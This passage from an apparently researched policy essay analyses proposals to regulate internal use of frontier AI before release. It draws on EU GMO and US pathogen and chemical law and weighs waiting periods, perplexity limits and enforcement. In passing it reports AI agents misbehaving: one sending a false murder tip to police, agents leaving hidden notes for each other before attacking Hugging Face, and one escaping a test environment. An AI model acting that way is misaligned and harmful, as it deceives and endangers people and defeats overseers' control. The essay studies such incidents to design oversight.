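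Once the work begins, users must report accidents immediately, and tell the authority as soon as possible about any change that could significantly affect the risk. The authority carries out inspections and can suspend or end the work. If a leak could seriously endanger people outside, an emergency plan must be in place before the work starts, and the public must have access to information about it. Users can ask the authority to keep commercial details confidential, but not the location of the work, its class, the containment measures or the evaluation of foreseeable harm.

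Most of this work doesn't need the strictest procedure. A European Commission report covering 2009 to 2014, summarised by Parltrack, found that most operations were in class 1 or 2 and few were in class 3 or 4.

Different rules apply when a genetically modified organism leaves containment. Under the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), a company needs written consent to run a field trial, and the authorities must consult the public. To sell the organism, the company needs a separate consent, which lasts for at most ten years, and must label the product and monitor its effects. Other member states can object to the sale. Under the directive's "step by step" principle, companies should reduce containment and increase the scale only if earlier results show that the next step is safe. A developer following the same principle could test a model in a sealed environment, then try it on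 low-stakes internal work, and only then give it to outside partners or the public.

The two directives require different evidence because they deal with different dangers. A laboratory must show that it can contain an organism, while a seller must show that the organism is safe once released. The laboratory rules aren't necessarily weaker, since a laboratory needs written consent just to work with class 4 organisms, some of which would probably never be approved for sale. None of the American state laws requires such consent for internal use of an AI model, however dangerous the model is.

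An internal agent that can act on live websites is not contained. It is closer to a field trial than to a laboratory experiment, even if only an employee can start it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was running as such an agent when it sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The European contained-use directive generally exempts organisms already approved for sale, provided that users follow the conditions of the approval. AI law should not copy this exemption. Haiku was already on sale when it sent the tip, so a similar exemption for released models would have exempted the agent from the rules.

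Another provision might apply better to AI. Under it, supplying a modified micro-organism to someone else for contained use doesn't count as putting it on the market. A similar rule could treat a model's limited release to partners as internal use if they had the same protections as the developer.

The European rules on release also show what can happen when one of the two systems is too strict. EuropaBio, the biotechnology industry's association, complained in *Building beyond the Biotech Act to unlock microbial innovation* (July 2026) that the EU had never approved a genetically modified microbial product outside healthcare. EuropaBio wants looser rules, but governments also see a need for change. A proposal summarised in the European Parliament's *Placing on the market of genetically modified micro-organisms* would update the release directive, and The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt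 stance on biotech law overhaul* reported that member states had agreed their negotiating position. Inf'OGM, which campaigns on genetically modified organisms, expected that talks with Parliament could begin in early 2027. An AI law that made release this difficult but allowed internal use would leave the best models with their developers indefinitely.

### Pathogens and chemicals in American law

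Stix and colleagues found that American law also regulates some dangerous products long before anyone sells them. Nobody may possess or use certain pathogens and toxins, including the Ebola virus, without a certificate of registration from the Department of Health and Human Services. Applicants need plans for security, biosafety and incident response, and must pass a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. Laboratories must register whatever their intended use, even if they have no plans for a product.

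A company that makes a new chemical normally has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency, but it is exempt if it makes only a small quantity solely for research and development. Before exposing anyone to the chemical, it must still assess the health risks and warn the people who may come into contact with it, including its own employees. A "small" quantity is no more than the research reasonably needs, and the exemption ends if the company uses any of the chemical for another commercial purpose. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could test a model with its safeguards off without asking permission, but would lose the exemption as soon as staff used that version to write code for a product.

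## What would the proposed rules do in practice?

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. All five would affect a model before its release. Within two days critics had called the plan too weak, and one had proposed a stricter version. The proposals differ in how long they would delay AI R&D and in whether outsiders could tell that a company had broken the rules.

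### Amodei's five principles

Amodei presents the principles as an early outline:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
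3. Companies would give embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies would wait, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. The law would set capability thresholds, and would block the training or deployment of models that reached one without matching gains in safety and security.

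The fourth principle is a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. Amodei adds that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points.

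Anthropic has started doing part of this voluntarily. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work can continue during that time, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Amodei calls the company's steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic may lengthen the wait and has delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest.

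Anthropic's pause on general releases is due to last until its misuse filters improve. Until then, the 14-day rule lets staff use a new model for AI R&D after two weeks, but the public can't use it.

### Risk assessment before internal use

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued for something like the first principle almost two years earlier. It said that internal use could pose unacceptable risks, and so could merely storing a powerful model's weights, because someone might steal them. METR wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to test for dangerous abilities earlier.

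Amodei's version schedules assessments at the start of training and the start of internal use, but problems can develop between the two. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another during training runs in May, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. An assessment at the start of training would have been too early to find this behaviour, and one at the start of ordinary internal use might have come after the attack.

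Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident. It also points out that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but OpenAI's account of the incident supports it.

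If companies had to file each assessment in advance, a regulator that knew staff were using a model could easily spot a missing assessment. Discovering that staff are using the model is harder, because internal use has no public start date. Detecting a poor assessment is harder still. METR's reviewers needed the private version of Anthropic's August report to see how weak some of the company's monitoring was.

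### Capability thresholds and OpenAI's limits

A threshold rule applies only once a model reaches a set level of ability. The developer might then have to keep the model away from training code until the developer's monitoring passed an agreed test. This avoids restricting weaker models, but someone has to decide when a model has crossed the threshold. Even with unusually good access to Anthropic, METR could conclude only that the company's July models had plausibly crossed one.

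Someone also has to decide when the limits end. *openai has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises OpenAI's framework on this point. If OpenAI finds that a model has "Critical" cyber ability, it must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The post calls this circular and complains that OpenAI has never published the standard. Outsiders therefore wouldn't know what OpenAI's safety committee had required, even if the committee followed the process perfectly.

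On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not propose where to set this limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

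The proposal is to measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had put the idea forward a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published the company's scores and acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. A developer can measure perplexity after pretraining, before staff or customers have used the model, so a limit at that point would restrict internal use and release equally.

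Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), he objected that each company measures perplexity on its own code, so nobody can compare the scores. He also warned that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring answers, and that this might be more dangerous. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 as equals because their pretraining scores are almost the same, although they got 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability.

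A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing, but thought it much better than computing power, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently.

Outsiders can't currently check a reported perplexity score, because the test text is the company's private code. An independent body could write a common test and run it on every company's models, but it would need access to them straight after pretraining. The test would confirm only the score, so the body would have to judge separately whether the safeguards were good enough.

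### A waiting period before AI R&D

A waiting period depends on dates, so it requires fewer judgements. It is meant to slow the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next, and it also gives a developer time to look for faults. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's Code of Practice as treating at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic's 14-day wait contains only ten working days, about half of that minimum, while a 60-day wait would be long enough to meet it.

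The easiest way around a wait is to use an earlier copy of the model. The 14-day wait in Anthropic's pledge starts when training ends, but developers save snapshots throughout training. A company could use a nearly finished snapshot for AI R&D, finish training weeks later, and then observe the wait for the final version.

The proposal by annawang would apply the waiting period to each snapshot of a model. The developer would first send an auditor the snapshot's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, and could then use the snapshot only for safety testing until the wait was over. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any snapshot in it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Because the comparison is always with that last model, a developer couldn't avoid the rule by making a series of small improvements. A developer that wrongly claimed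 its model was exempt would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named snapshot early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

The developer could keep training a snapshot during the wait. annawang argues that pausing training as well would give companies a reason to set aside fewer snapshots for testing, and that better training methods would accumulate during the pause and could produce a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumed.

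Companies and regulators would also disagree about what counts as AI R&D. Amodei describes a spectrum that runs from routine jobs, such as writing code to filter data, to models that build their successors without human involvement. The wait is supposed to separate the two ends, but many jobs have more than one purpose. A tool that makes agents more reliable helps both the accounts department and the people training the next model. Under its pledge, Anthropic decides for itself whether the exemption for safety work covers a mixed project, such as its agents' work on supervising stronger models. The rule annawang proposes would avoid most of these disputes by forbidding every use of a new model except safety testing, but it would also prohibit harmless office work.

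A hash of a model's weights can prove that a developer had them on a given date, but not whether anyone used the model the next day. To find that out, an auditor would have to check which models were running on the company's research computers, or read the logs. An embedded evaluator could do this, while a regulator without such access would probably have to rely on a whistleblower. Even an embedded evaluator might miss a researcher who asked the new model for ideas during a safety test and then gave those ideas to an older model to carry out.

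### Public release first

Patel would require a model to have been publicly available for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor, so a developer could never use a private model for this purpose. Brinton's simpler rule requires public release but no waiting period. Brinton didn't think this rule would slow development enough by itself, but considered it a clear policy that would not badly reduce companies' income.

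The main danger of a public-first rule is that it could lead a company to release a model before it is ready, because each extra week spent improving the filters would also delay AI R&D by a week. Patel worries about the opposite, that companies will stop releasing their best models because the public and the government might blame them for lost jobs. The same incentive would discourage companies from withholding models.

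Governments could also delay releases. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists the export controls on Fable 5 among recent examples. Under Patel's rule, an order that kept a model from the public would also stop its developer from using it to build a successor, whether or not officials intended that.

The law would have to define how closely the public model must match the internal one. Patel would let Fable's release count for Mythos, although Mythos Preview and Fable 5 were different models. If the definition were loose, a company could release a weaker related model and keep using the stronger one internally.

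A breach of this rule would be somewhat easier to detect, because anyone can see when a model became public. If a company had released nothing new for a year, any use of a newer model in AI R&D would break the rule, and one leaked log could reveal it. Employees might also reveal it by accident. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux has spoken openly about how much Astra helped the Codex team before the model's general release, and under this rule such a remark would be grounds for an investigation. Outsiders would still need access to establish that the internal and public models matched.

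### One model under four waits

Suppose a model finishes training on 24 February 2026 and a model of its class is released to the public on 9 June. The dates are illustrative and come from Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and its launch of Fable 5.

| Rule | Clock starts | First day of AI R&D use | Days after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment, 14 days | End of training | 10 March | 14 |
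| Amodei's proposal, 60 days | End of training | 25 April | 60 |
| Amodei's proposal, 90 days | End of training | 25 May | 90 |
| Patel's rule, 90 days in public | Public release | 7 September | 195 |

More than half of the delay under Patel's rule comes from the 105 days before release. Under either version of Amodei's proposal, staff could use the model for AI R&D before the public could use it.

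The example treats 24 February as the end of training, but that was the day staff received an early version. It also treats Mythos Preview and Fable 5 as one model, although a strict rule would require a separate wait for each. It ignores the suspension of Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July. Under Patel's rule, the date would move to 26 September if those 19 days didn't count towards the 90, or to 29 September if the clock restarted on 1 July. Most importantly, the example assumes that Anthropic would have released the model on the same day under every rule, but the company might have released it sooner if its research had to wait for the release.

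### How much time would a wait buy?

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude will bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would then postpone that point by 84 days. He calls this estimate optimistic because there may be fewer than six generations left and because it assumes no progress during the waits.

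Research would continue during a wait, using the best model that had already completed one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, took this into account by running the proposal through a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delays are longer than the waits, probably because a late start on one model also delays those that follow. Even the 126-day delay, about a third of a year, is shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped in an earlier essay pacing might provide.

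Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, reports similar results. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI R&D by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures generously assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company observed the wait throughout. The six-week delay to pretraining would gain only two or three days, because other research would continue. All these estimates are uncertain and come from the same project's modelling, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

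Lifland still welcomes waiting periods, but wants longer ones and prefers a cap on the share of a company's computing power used for capabilities research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo argue that a cap would slow that research immediately, while a wait would have more lasting effects. They rate the two about equally and would ideally combine them. A cap would also depend on a definition of capabilities research, so it wouldn't end the disputes over what counts.

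Mowshowitz objects to the strategy behind the proposals. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead a "Race to the Top", in which good safety practices at one company pressure the others to copy them. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, and points out that the company also speeds up the race to superintelligence by competing in it.

Amodei's essay partly answers these critics. It rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because Amodei believes companies can build it safely. Amodei also argues that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor at once. That is true, but the benefit is much smaller than that of an extra year. The 14-day experiment may be most useful as practice, which Lifland also values. If the embedded evaluators check, it can show whether a company can keep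 a new model out of the company's own research.

### Rivals who do not comply

Häggström also criticises Anthropic for refusing to adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, unconditionally. But a company acting alone delays only its own models, and if a less careful rival took the lead, the danger might arrive just as soon. OpenAI makes a similar point in favour of shared rules. According to Constantin, it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and said that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

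A federal law would remove this problem among American companies, as long as regulators could catch anyone who cheated. A company that ignored the wait would gain more the longer its honest competitors were delayed, so a 90-day wait needs better inspection than a 14-day one.

The law would not bind Chinese developers. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. If Gould and Bostock are right about the effect of a 60-day wait, it would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead, assuming that Chinese companies kept their present pace. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter export controls, and Mowshowitz agrees that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

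Lifland doubts that a domestic slowdown can be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years and America's lead is much shorter. Lifland would pause AI R&D as soon as possible to show China that America was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. An international agreement would need far more inspection than a domestic law. Each government could see what the other country's companies had released, but to enforce a waiting period it would need inspectors inside those companies' laboratories.
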